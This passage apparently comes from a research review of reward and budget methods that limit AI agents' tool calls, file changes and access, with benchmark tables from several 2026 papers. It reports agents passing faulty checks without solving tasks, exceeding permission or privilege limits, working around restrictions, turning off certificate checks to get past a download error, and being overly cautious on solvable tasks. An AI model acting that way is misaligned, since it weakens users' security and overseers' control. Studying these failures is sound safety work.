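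The share of passes that are false is also likely to be highest on hard tasks. Suppose that 1% of all attempts pass the check without solving the task, whatever the task. If the agent solves the task in 90% of attempts, about one pass in ninety is false, but if it solves the task in only 4%, one pass in five is false. For code, the overall share may be far above 2%, since METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Many of those patches were not especially small, however.

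The closest experiment concerns lucky answers rather than faulty tests. *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks in 22 languages. The model could answer directly or first call a translation tool, up to twice. For a language it barely understands, translation is usually necessary, but a direct answer is occasionally correct anyway. That one success makes zero calls the minimum, so every attempt that translated the question incurs a penalty. The paper describes a feedback loop in which the model translates less and less.

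They compared a flat penalty per call, OTC-PO, and their own "gated" method, which penalizes calls only after enough direct answers in the group are correct:

| Test | Flat penalty | OTC-PO | Gated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, widely used languages | 82.0 | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| Questions, low-resource languages | 48.7 | 50.2 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, low-resource languages | 51.5 | 42.2 | 61.2 |

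On questions in low-resource languages, OTC-PO did worse than a model trained without a translation tool, which scored 54.0. The sampled minimum cannot fully explain this, because the flat penalty did about as badly. Under both methods, one lucky direct answer is enough to make translation look wasteful.

A lucky answer should pass the success check, but guessing does not succeed often enough to meet the reliability target in Yin and Feng's definition.

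*ShorterBetter* tested a more extreme error, in which failed attempts set the target. In one experiment, Yi and colleagues removed correctness from the method entirely and always used the shortest answer as the target. In another, they kept the reward for correctness but used the shortest answer instead of the average when a group had no correct answer. Training collapsed within 100 steps in both experiments. The second result is more worrying because the target was wrong only for questions the model could not yet solve.

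None of these experiments introduced a known share of false passes and measured how the allowance changed. That would be easy to do with a coding benchmark by withholding some of its tests during training and using them in the evaluation.

### A combination that no attempt achieved

Methods that count only tool calls have a single minimum to estimate. With several quantities, taking each minimum separately can produce an allowance that no attempt met:

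| Successful attempt | Packages installed | Files edited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| Separate minimums | 0 | 1 |

A exceeds this allowance by one package and B by four files, and it may be impossible to complete the task without either the extra package or the extra files. The problem gets worse as researchers track more quantities. If three quantities varied independently and without ties, one attempt would have the smallest value of all three in only one of every 64 groups of eight attempts. Real quantities are often related, so the true rate would be higher, but agents often avoid one kind of footprint by accepting more of another.

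The remedy is to base the allowance on whole attempts. If researchers are willing to weight the parts of the footprint against each other, they can add up each attempt's weighted footprint and use the attempt with the lowest total. Otherwise, they can keep every success that no other success beats and penalize an attempt only for its distance from the nearest one, as with the alternative permission sets discussed earlier. Here, both A and B would then keep their full reward. A larger sample helps because it uncovers more alternatives, but any false pass in it can still look unbeatable and be kept.

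### When tool use falls to zero

The sampled minimum depends on the agent and falls as training makes attempts with few calls more common, so a number of calls that was acceptable earlier in training becomes excessive. If every success were genuine and reliable, the sampled minimum would never fall below the true minimum, but a lucky or false pass can push it lower. Once the minimum for a question has reached zero in OTC-PO, a successful attempt that makes one search keeps only 0.87 of the reward (with c = 4), so a search that raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% lowers the expected reward.

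Ye and colleagues, who set fixed budgets in *CARE-PO* partly to avoid this drift, also reimplemented OTC-PO and trained models of three sizes with it. The 27B model's tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300 of 500. In a run of 1,000 steps, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training also fell. The 4B and 9B models did not collapse.

An agent in this state has little chance of recovering. When no attempt in the group uses a tool, there is no evidence that tools would have helped. All the attempts also have the same number of calls, so the efficiency factor no longer distinguishes between them.

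Before the collapse, the 27B model did well. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that call for several tools, it answered 52.1% correctly with 5.6 calls per question, compared with 51.3% and 10.7 calls before training. The 4B model also held its accuracy on GAIA while halving its calls, but it lost a lot on four other sets of questions that it had not trained on:

| Test | Correct before training | Correct after OTC-PO |
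|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| HotpotQA | 45.2% | 30.6% |
| MuSiQue | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| Bamboogle | 47.2% | 33.6% |

So a model can lose necessary calls without collapsing, and a single benchmark may not reveal it.

It is unclear how much the drifting minimum contributed to the collapse at 27B. *CARE-PO* stayed well above zero calls at the same size, but it differs from OTC-PO in several ways besides its fixed budgets. There is also evidence that collapse can happen without a sampled minimum. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) used a penalty that rises with the number of calls, applies only to correct attempts, and does not depend on a minimum. When they added it directly to the reward, training became unstable near step 1,100 and collapsed. They blame GRPO's standardization of rewards, which magnifies small differences once nearly every attempt succeeds and gives correct attempts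 a negative advantage if they made more calls than average.

### *AdaTIR* and OTC-PO compared

Fang and Sun object that OTC-PO relies on a biased estimate of the minimum and penalizes calls on easy and hard tasks alike. They compare the two methods on AIME problems with a 1.5B model. Since the code for OTC-PO was not public, they used its published scores. ToRL, the baseline in both papers, rewards only correct answers.

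| Method | Call limit | AIME 2024 correct | AIME 2024 calls | AIME 2025 correct | AIME 2025 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | 3 | 23.3% | 2.2 | 23.3% | 2.3 |
| OTC-PO | 3 | 20.0% | 1.1 | 20.0% | 1.1 |
| ToRL | 1 | 26.7% | 0.9 | 26.7% | 1.0 |
| *AdaTIR* | 1 | 33.3% | 0.5 | 26.7% | 0.7 |

*AdaTIR* reports more than 3.6 times as many correct answers per call as OTC-PO on AIME 2024. Most of that gap comes from the call limit, since lowering the limit from three to one raised the baseline's figure by a factor of 2.8. Compared with its own baseline, *AdaTIR* improved the figure by 124% on AIME 2024 and 43% on AIME 2025, while OTC-PO improved it by 72% and 80%, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

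*AdaTIR* has stronger evidence on easy problems, where it compares its method with GRPO under the same limit. On GSM8K, a 7B model's calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%.

### Penalizing later, less, or separately

Several methods weaken the penalty on tasks the agent has not mastered. *AdaTIR* applies it only when more than a fifth of the attempts in a group succeed. EAPO compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt, but scales the penalty by the success rate. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, excess calls can reduce the reward by at most a quarter, and if all 16 succeed, they can remove nearly all of it.

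A high success rate does not show that a task is easy without tools, though. An agent that always succeeds by searching has a success rate of 100%, even if it could never answer from memory. The gate in *Translate-R1* therefore counts only successes without a tool. To see the gate's effect, suppose an agent makes groups of eight attempts without a tool, and a penalty applies only if at least five are correct. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, at least one is correct in 57% of groups, but at least five are correct in only 0.04%. If each has a 90% chance, at least five are correct in 99.5% of groups.

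Jayarao and colleagues found that their gated model matched the score of a model trained without a penalty, at 66% of the translation cost. But the gate relies on counting attempts made without tools, so an agent that always uses a tool would never trigger it. Adding EAPO's forced tool-free attempts would solve this.

Another approach is to calculate efficiency separately from correctness. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Metis to answer questions about images using code and search tools. They calculate one advantage from the correctness of all the attempts, and another from the number of tool calls in the correct ones. An attempt with T calls gets an efficiency score of 1/(T + 1), and the efficiency advantage is zero unless at least two attempts are correct. In the update, the correctness advantage has a weight of 1.0 and the efficiency advantage has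 a weight of 0.15.

This delays the penalty without a schedule. Early in training, few groups contain two correct answers, so the model mostly learns to be correct, and the pressure to make fewer tool calls grows as it improves. Metis used tools on 2% of questions, compared with 98% under ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy rose on all five benchmarks in the comparison. On V*, which tests the perception of small details, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.1%.

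Those benchmarks may not have needed tools much, since the underlying model scored 86.4% on V* before any of this training. Raising the weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks. Accuracy on V* fell to 87.4%, below that of the model trained with no efficiency signal.

Metis divides the efficiency scores by their standard deviation, so small differences in the number of calls can still have a large effect. *R²* (2026) also compares call counts only among correct attempts, but divides the differences by the fixed maximum number of calls. With a limit of ten, one extra call changes the signal by a tenth. This gave a smaller saving of 12.4% compared with GRPO, at similar accuracy.

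*AdaTIR* handles the same problem by clipping the efficiency signal to slightly less than the size of the correctness signal plus a small constant, so that making fewer calls rarely outweighs being correct. With clipping, training remained stable and the model solved 26.7% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 20.0% when the penalty was part of the reward.

### A quantile instead of the minimum

A simple way to reduce the influence of one odd attempt is to use a higher-ranked success, such as the second smallest or the one at the lower quartile, which a quarter of the successes do not exceed. With the same assumptions as before, this is how often lean attempts (10% of successes) or false passes (2%) would set the allowance:

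| Allowance taken from | Lean, 8 successes | False, 8 successes | Lean, 32 successes | False, 32 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest success | 57% | 15% | 97% | 48% |
| Second smallest | 19% | 1% | 84% | 13% |
| Lower quartile | 19% | 1% | 1% | under 0.01% |

The lower quartile almost eliminates false passes, but it also misses the genuine lean route. No quantile can tell the two apart, since both appear as rare successes that used few resources. With 32 successes, the second smallest is a reasonable compromise for these shares.

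A quantile also leaves some slack, unlike the minimum, because every success at or below it keeps its full reward. The drawback is that the agent has no incentive to take an efficient route it has discovered, unless that route becomes common for other reasons.

Stricter checking would address the problem more directly. Only the smallest successful attempt sets the allowance, so researchers could run extra tests or probes on that attempt alone and move to the next smallest if it fails. To guard against lucky answers, they could instead require the approach used in that attempt to succeed several times.

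Other methods use more of the group than its smallest success. To adjust reasoning length, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorts the answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. It then favors shorter or longer answers, or does nothing if the comparison is inconclusive. In a group of 16, one lucky short answer changes the shorter half's accuracy by only 12.5 percentage points.

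*Incentivizing Dual Process Thinking for Efficient Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a budget that loosens as success becomes rarer:

budget = p · (average length of correct answers) + (1 − p) · (longest answer),

where p is the share of answers that are correct. Applied to tool calls, if correct attempts average 4 calls and the longest attempt makes 20, the budget is 4 when every attempt succeeds and 16 when a quarter do. A single cheap success has little effect on it, but a single very long failure can raise it a great deal.

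A quantile or an average still drifts if researchers recalculate it during training, because an agent that learns to stay below the current lower quartile will lower the next one. The method that introduced the budget formula above avoids this drift because researchers sample the answers and calculate the budget before training begins.

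## How is a budget fixed for each task before training?

A budget is an allowance that researchers fix for one task before training or before the run. It doesn't fall as the agent gets used to making fewer calls, but any mistake in it lasts for the whole of training, so the estimate has to be fairly good from the start. The estimate also has to come from something other than the agent's current behavior, such as a recorded solution or a person's judgment of what the task needs.

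### Shortening a recorded solution

In *CARE-PO*, Ye and colleagues take their budgets from MiroVerse, a public collection of about 148,000 recorded attempts at research questions. They keep successful recordings with at least five tool calls, about 64,000 in all, and process each one as follows:

1. A judge (a language model) reads the recording and reduces it to a chain of essential steps. The number of steps is the proposed budget.
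2. The judge lists the facts in that chain that the agent had to get from a tool. This is the evidence checklist.
3. A second prompt shows the chain, but not how the judge arrived at it, and starts from the assumption that the budget is too low. It asks whether each step uses only information from the question or an earlier result, whether the chain holds together, and whether an agent could really finish in that many calls.
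4. If the check fails, the judge estimates again with a higher budget. If the budget has to rise to the full length of the recording, the researchers discard the task.

The judge only reads the recording, whereas a removal test would rerun the task without the dropped calls. Reading takes much less work, but it makes the budget a matter of the judge's opinion.

Ye and colleagues then kept only tasks whose recording had at least twice as many calls as the budget. Of the 1,825 tasks that passed this and two other filters, they trained on 300, with budgets of 3, 4 or 5 calls and recordings of 7 to 12 calls. The agent therefore never trained on a task whose recorded solution was already close to the budget, or on one that needed ten or twenty calls.

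### The reward around the budget

The reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor:

- value = 1 for a success, or b · coverage for a failure
- efficiency factor = 1 + λ · tanh(γ · (1 − u))
- u = (calls + repeated calls)/budget + (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of the evidence checklist that the attempt found. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice, and missing half the evidence counts as much as using half the budget. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, so with λ at 0.5 the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The partial credit b is at most 0.30, so a failed attempt can earn at most 0.45, and a successful one always earns more.

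With γ = 1, full evidence and no repeats, the factor works out as follows:

| Budget | Calls | u | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 13 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 1.15 |

The first two attempts each exceed their budget by three calls, but the penalty is much larger on the smaller task because u measures calls relative to the budget.

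The last two rows show that *CARE-PO* keeps rewarding savings below the budget, whereas a pure excess penalty would give 1.00 to every success within it. This makes the method less sensitive to bad estimates, because a wrong budget changes how strongly the reward favors fewer calls but never reverses the preference. However, the agent always gains from dropping another call, even one it needs. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), which trains search agents, goes further. One factor in its reward is the unused share of the budget, so a correct answer that uses the whole budget earns nothing from that part of the reward.

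The evidence term is meant to keep an agent from cutting too many tool calls. A correct answer with no tool calls has no coverage, so u is 1 and the factor is 1.00, the same as for an attempt that found all the evidence and used its whole budget. An agent that already knows the answer can raise the factor to 1.16 by making two calls that retrieve all the evidence. The method therefore counts gathering the evidence as part of the task, even when the model remembers the answer.

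The agents used fewer calls than their budgets allowed. In the last fifth of training, successful attempts at tasks with a budget of five calls averaged 3.15 for the 4B model, 2.91 for the 9B model and 3.54 for the 27B model.

The prompt for most attempts carries a tag asking for low or high effort, which lets a user choose between the two settings after training. γ is higher for low effort, so near the budget the penalty for an extra call is 2.25 times as large as it is at high effort. The researchers also add the recorded solution to each GRPO group and never let it receive a negative advantage. When most of the agent's own attempts fail, the recording moves the model back toward using tools, which helps prevent the collapse to zero calls that they saw with OTC-PO.

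### Fewer calls, but some of them necessary

On GAIA's 165 research questions, averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Model | Setting | Correct | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 27.5% | 8.27 |
| 4B | Low effort | 31.9% | 5.01 |
| 4B | High effort | 31.9% | 7.60 |
| 9B | Untrained | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| 9B | Low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| 9B | High effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |
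| 27B | Untrained | 51.3% | 10.66 |
| 27B | Low effort | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| 27B | High effort | 54.7% | 6.12 |

Every setting reduced calls, and only one lowered accuracy, by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points. But only the 9B model answered more questions correctly at high effort than at low effort, so the extra calls did not reliably improve accuracy.

The drop in attempts that reached the limit of 20 calls accounts for 58.5% of the calls saved. The untrained 9B model reached that limit in 15.6% of its attempts and almost always answered those questions wrongly. At low effort, 1.4% of attempts reached it.

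The researchers also had a judge label each call. Of the calls that training removed from the 9B model at low effort, 58% repeated earlier calls, 20% brought no new information, and 21% were necessary. Training therefore removed about one necessary call per question, roughly a third of those the untrained model made. Accuracy on GAIA still held up, perhaps because the model wasted fewer attempts in loops, or because the judge labeled some dispensable calls as necessary.

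The 9B model lost accuracy at both low and high effort on four other sets of questions it had not trained on. On 2Wiki, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. Most questions in these sets need only two lookups, which leaves few wasted calls to remove, and at low effort the model made 23% as many calls as before. OTC-PO, which uses a drifting minimum, lost less accuracy on 2Wiki at this size, scoring 70.6%.

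The other two sizes did better. The 27B model did not differ significantly from the untrained model at either setting. At low effort, the 4B model kept nearly all of its accuracy on HotpotQA (44.8%), whereas OTC-PO had lowered it by almost 15 points. A fixed budget evidently helps at some sizes but doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps the calls it needs. The paper does not include the obvious comparison, an excess penalty with the same budgets.

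### Stating the budget in the prompt

It would be simpler to tell the agent its budget and skip the training. Ye and colleagues tried this with the 9B model on GAIA:

| Method | Correct | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| No budget, no training | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| Call budget stated in the prompt | 35.4% | 8.50 |
| Low-effort tag, no training | 37.0% | 7.01 |
| Low-effort tag after training | 39.8% | 3.42 |

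The stated budget lowered accuracy without reducing calls. The tag alone removed about one call per question and lowered accuracy by three points. Ye and colleagues point out that a tag specifies how much effort the model should make but not which calls are redundant.

A running count is a stronger form of the same idea. At every step, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds a short block to the prompt showing how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain. The model no longer has to keep count, but this doesn't seem to be enough to keep it within budget. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave each tool a price and told agents how much money they had left after every call. Strong models still often overspent, mostly on repeated retries and unproductive exploration. Models with more advanced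 reasoning stayed within budget more often, but they did so by being overly cautious, which left many solvable tasks unsolved. Similarly, in *To Call or Not to Call*, most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still exceeded explicit limits on calls.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trained 4B and 9B Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday requests by writing code. At every turn, the prompt gave the total and remaining budget in tokens, steps or calls. Even with this information, untrained models struggled to succeed within the budget. Models trained with a penalty for exceeding the budget did substantially better. They also beat models that saw the same budgets in training but were rewarded only for success. The gains carried over to budgets not used in training.

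These budgets differ from those in *CARE-PO* because Lamb and colleagues draw each one at random, independently of the task. Each budget therefore represents how much a user is willing to allow, and it may be too small for the task. A model trained this way learns to stay within a stated limit, but someone still has to know what limit is reasonable.

Liu and colleagues argue against training in their setting because tool prices and reliability change after training ends. They instead use a planner outside the agent. It simulates the rest of the agent's plan, divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success, and blocks the next action if the total exceeds the remaining money. For example, a two-dollar call with a 50% chance of success counts as four dollars. The argument is persuasive for money but weaker for changed files or permissions, where the harm from an unnecessary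 action doesn't depend on market prices.

### Authority envelopes

An authority envelope is a budget with a separate limit for each kind of access. A single number could not allow an agent to write to a database while forbidding it to read passwords. Tu and Tu use the six kinds listed earlier, from writing to leaving persistent state, and rate each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent only has to suggest a fix for a reported bug, it needs only to read, and any write is excess. If it has to copy information from an outside service into a database, the envelope must allow both external access and writing.

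A program called the broker rates every action twice. Before execution, it examines the command, its options, the files it names and the tool it calls. Afterward, it checks file differences, process records and service logs to see what happened. For each kind of access, it keeps the higher of the two ratings. A script that looks harmless but writes outside the project therefore gets a high rating, as does a dangerous command that the broker blocked before it ran.

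The full reward is

R = 0.60S + 0.20E − 0.20P − 0.05U + 0.10H − 0.75B − 0.05Fᵤ − 0.12Fᵣ.

S is success and E is whether the agent gathered enough evidence. P is the penalty for access above the envelope. U penalizes long or looping runs, H rewards asking a person for help when appropriate, B measures the severity of blocked actions, Fᵤ marks malformed actions, and Fᵣ marks forbidden reads. B has the largest weight, so much of the agent's restraint may come from the penalty for blocked actions rather than from the envelope. Tu and Tu did not test the parts separately and list this as future work.

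#### A hundred writes

P depends mainly on the highest level the agent reached, so the number of actions matters little. Suppose changing an ordinary file rates 0.5 for writing. On a read-only task, the excess is 0.5 whether the agent makes one write or a hundred. If the task requires one edit and the envelope allows 0.5, a hundred edits give an excess of zero.

The rating for acting broadly can reflect the difference only if the broker detects it. One command that rewrites a hundred files should get a high rating for breadth, but a hundred commands that rewrite one file each may all get low ratings, in which case the highest of them is also low.

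Other parts of the method partly compensate for this. U grows with the number of actions, P includes a capped amount for excess at each step, and the success checks reject extra writes. An attempt also ends after 20 tool calls. In a longer coding task, where no check specifies the exact end state, the envelope would need to be supplemented with a count of changed files or lines.

#### What the training achieved

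Tu and Tu wrote 2,000 tasks and trained a 4B model on 1,500 of them. Over a third of the training tasks contain temptations such as planted secrets or malicious instructions. They tested the model on the other 500, including 200 from task families not used in training. They counted an attempt as a "safe success" if the agent completed the task, gathered the required evidence, left the right final state and stayed within its authority.

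| 2,896 test runs | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Success with excess access | 4.56% | 0.79% |

Only 3.8 of the 34 points gained come from a drop in successful runs that used excess access. The rest come from runs that previously failed, some of them perhaps because of an extra write. The training taught the model both to complete these tasks and to use less access.

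The figures in the table come from the best of three training runs, which differed only in their random seed. On a subset of 206 test tasks, the three runs reached 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29%, compared with 61.65% before training. Tu and Tu used this subset to choose the best run and then reported its result on all 500 tasks, so the headline figure somewhat overstates the improvement. The three runs average 90% on the subset, still a large improvement.

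A more serious limit is that Tu and Tu generated the tasks from templates, and even the unfamiliar families use the same broker and the same kinds of checks. The chosen model succeeded safely in all 1,020 runs on those families, which suggests they were not very hard. Tu and Tu also warn that the envelopes reflect their own judgments and that the results may not carry over to real repositories.

An outside test supports the warning. ToolPrivBench, the benchmark from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), offers agents a low-privilege and a high-privilege tool that can both do the job, and makes the low-privilege one fail temporarily. Its optional least-privilege prompt tells the agent to prefer the tool with fewer permissions and to retry, or try another tool at the same level, before escalating. These are the shares of 544 scenarios in which the agent used more privilege than it needed:

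| Model | Ordinary prompt | Least-privilege prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| Trained on the 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| Trained on 400 more tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% |

On the benchmark, the original training made no difference without the least-privilege wording in the prompt. The model improved without that wording only after training on 400 additional tasks, half of which imitated the benchmark's style. On Tu and Tu's own tasks, removing the wording did not change the trained model's rate of safe success. Envelope training seems to teach restraint in familiar situations but still require a prompt elsewhere.

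### Can a model write the envelope?

Writing 2,000 envelopes by hand is slow, and a language model could in principle read each task and propose the limits. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench to test this. For each of 120 realistic terminal tasks, the model must say which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the reference answers, and programs test whether the task still works under the proposed limits and whether an attack succeeds.

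Leading models erred both by granting too much and by granting too little, so making them uniformly stricter or looser would fix one error and worsen the other. More reasoning did not help, because it only made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake.

Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first imagines carrying out the task and lists everything it might need, then questions each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and it reduced successful attacks on every model.

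Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured both errors on a simpler problem. The 600 task descriptions come from an imaginary company, and the model chooses from 15 permissions, such as reading the database or sending external email. On 100 test tasks, the results were:

| Model | Tasks with an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission |
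|---|---|---|
| Simple word-count classifier | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on 500 examples | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples | 42% | 11% |

Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should miss a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, with a precision of at least 0.90. Neither RoBERTa-large nor Claude Haiku met this standard at any of six settings. Haiku came closest to the first condition, missing a needed permission in 10% of tasks, but its precision at that setting was only 0.697. An independent expert who relabeled the tasks agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the failure was not due to ambiguity about the right answer.

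Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better. But if the budgets used in training had an error rate like RoBERTa's, a correct solution would be penalized on a fifth of the tasks for using access it needed, and on nearly a quarter the agent could overreach in some way without penalty.

Agents that receive no explicit limits have to infer those limits while they work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents underspecified instructions and found that between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary. The agents mostly guessed the missing details and went ahead rather than failing.

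### Replaying the reference solution under the limit

Researchers can check whether a limit leaves a task solvable by running a reference solution under it. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Permission Denied* with Boundary-Bench, which adds security restrictions to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. Under the strictest policy, the agent has no administrator rights, can write only to its workspace and a few other folders, and can reach only a fixed list of 205 internet domains.

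The replay sorted the tasks into three groups:

| Result under the strictest policy | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The original reference solution still passes | 50 |
| The original fails, but the researchers wrote a compliant solution that passes | 32 |
| No compliant solution exists | 7 |

In the last group, the instructions themselves conflict with the policy. One task requires log files in a protected system folder, and another needs a data file from a website not on the list.

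A replay that passes proves that the limit is wide enough, but a failure shows only that this particular solution needs more. Of the 39 tasks whose reference solution failed, 32 were still solvable within the limit, so widening it after every failure would usually have been a mistake. To avoid that mistake, somebody had to write 32 new solutions.

The success check can also fail solutions that comply with the policy. In five tasks, it searched for the result only in a place the policy had closed to the agent. One of these tasks is to build the database program SQLite and make it available. Agents built it in their workspace, but the check covered only the locations an administrator would normally use, and none of 36 attempts passed. When Davidovich and colleagues extended the check to include the workspace, 80.6% passed. Without that correction, training under this limit would have taught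 the agent that a compliant solution gets no reward.

A limit can make a task harder even if the task remains solvable. Across 12 models, the strictest policy lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, and raised the average cost to 2.59 times its former level. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still passed, the success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, and the cost rose to 1.14 times its former level. Replaying the reference solutions before training therefore also predicts which tasks a limit will affect most.

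The same procedure could test a limit on changed files or installed packages. It could also improve the budgets in *CARE-PO*. If researchers replayed the judge's shortened chain and it still produced the answer, they would know the budget is achievable without relying on a second prompt. Live web searches would make this check unreliable because their results can change between the recording and the replay.

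### Hard limits and graded penalties

A hard limit either stops the agent or takes away the whole reward when it goes over. A graded penalty takes away more as the agent goes further. This table compares two hard rules that Lamb and colleagues tested with a relative excess penalty at λ = 0.5:

| Attempt | Zero reward over budget | −1 over budget | Excess penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
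| Success, 10% over | 0 | −1 | 0.95 |
| Success, 100% over | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, 100% over | 0 | −1 | −0.50 |

If exceeding the budget earns zero reward, a success one call over budget scores the same as a failure, so the agent learns nothing from a group with no success within the budget. If exceeding the budget earns −1, a failure within the budget scores higher than a success over it, so an agent that is unlikely to finish within the budget does best to stop before exceeding it.

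Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives, and none was best on every measure. The −1 rule generally produced the agents that stayed within budget most often. A graded rule, which leaves the reward unchanged up to the budget and then subtracts an amount that rises along an S-shaped curve, most often had the highest rate of success within budget. A third rule combines a graded penalty with one that grows with how often the agent has been exceeding the budget. It came closest to the best result on average.

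The choice between a graded penalty and a hard limit should also depend on how reliable the estimate is. If a budget is 10% too low, a graded penalty removes about a twentieth of a perfect attempt's reward, while a hard limit removes all of it. In *DetourBench*, a hard budget of one and a half times the true minimum still caused nearly all the failures. Hard limits on the number of calls therefore work best when they are generous and serve only to end runaway attempts. *RoboHarness-RL* sets each task's limit at 80, 120, 160 or 200 model calls to cover the longest successful demonstration, and uses its graded penalty to discourage excess calls within that limit. The limit of 20 calls in *CARE-PO* also exceeds the longest recording of any training task.

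Access is different, because a single breach can do irreversible harm that a small deduction from the reward does not undo. But hard limits on access also have side effects. The agents in Boundary-Bench were not told the policy and learned of it only through error messages. They rarely gave up and instead looked for another way, and even in successful runs they used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens than without the restrictions. On one task, compiling a large program, the success rate stayed at 84% while the typical cost nearly tripled, mostly because the agent rebuilt tools it could no longer install as usual. Since limiting one kind of footprint can enlarge another, an agent that also faces a penalty on calls or files should get a larger allowance for them when its access is tight.

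Tu and Tu recommend training to reduce how often the agent tries to get more access than it needs, and ordinary permission controls to stop it when it does.

### Setting a budget without a reference solution

*CARE-PO* needs a successful recording for every training task, and Ye and colleagues leave tasks without one to future work. Several substitutes exist, differing in who judges how much a task requires.

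A task's budget can be set from an estimate of how long an expert would take. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing programs, allows 14 tool calls per minute of estimated expert time, so a three-minute task gets 42. This rule is quick to apply and works for tasks that have no recorded solution. The limit is loose, though, so an agent that needs five calls could waste dozens without reaching it.

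The owner of the agent can set limits by role. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes three levels. The agent always holds a small baseline of access. It can borrow more, up to an envelope that the owner sets in advance, by drawing on a budget that refills over time. Above the envelope is a fixed ceiling that no amount of budget can lift, such as a ban on combining untrusted input, private data and an outside channel in one session. Borrowing uses up the budget faster as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, at 1.5 times the normal rate with one of the three elements present and three times with two. This would sensibly combine graded and hard limits, and the owner would not need to predict each task exactly. Nobody has tested it yet, and the rates are as much a matter of judgment as Tu and Tu's ratings.

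The user's request may itself contain the limit. In Sharma, Jiang and colleagues' *PAuth*, submitting a task authorizes only the specific operations that the task implies. For example, a request to send Bob $100 permits only that transfer. This suits requests that name their operations, but it is hard to tell from "fix the failing build" which files the agent will have to change. Asking the user to approve each step is not a good substitute, since Tu and Tu report that Anthropic found users accepted about 93% of permission prompts.

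If the task has tests, researchers can narrow broad access with removal tests. The agent has to solve the task at least once with full access, but nobody has to write the solution. Shi and colleagues found that their method took an average of 44 seconds and cost an average of 22 cents per rule file, and that it wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless files.

A similar check could make up for errors in envelopes written by models. A model drafts the limits and then reviews each entry, as in the two-step method tested on AuthBench, and a capable agent attempts the task under them. If any attempt passes a thorough check, the limits are sufficient, and that attempt can serve as the missing reference solution. If every attempt fails, a person has to decide whether the limits are too tight, the check is too narrow or the task is just hard. That person may also have to choose among several minimal sets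 of permissions, like those Xu found.

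## What counts as necessary when an agent installs software?

A limit on calls or changed lines works reasonably well when each action changes about the same amount. But one short install command can add dozens of packages and thousands of files, all legitimate, while a change that weakens the security of the whole machine may take one line in a settings file. At the earlier penalty of 0.03 per changed file, an agent would lose 90 points for an install that adds 3,000 files, against a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

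Installing one package often adds others because most packages depend on other packages. When an agent requests a package, a program called a resolver works out which others it depends on and which versions are compatible. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) give the example of pandas, a Python library for tables of data. When asked for pandas alone, Python's installer, pip, adds five more packages.

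### Requests and effects

Suppose a user wants a script that summarizes a spreadsheet, and the script needs pandas. The agent can install it in an isolated environment, which is a folder in the project with its own copies of packages, or system-wide, where other programs share it. The table also includes a different kind of change, which an agent might make to get past a download error:

| What the agent does | Commands | Packages requested | Packages added | Where the changes land |
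|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates an isolated environment and installs pandas there | 2 | 1 | 6 | One folder in the project |
| Installs pandas system-wide | 1 | 1 | 6 | Folders that other programs use |
| Turns off certificate checks for all future downloads | 1 | 0 | 0 | One line in the user's settings |

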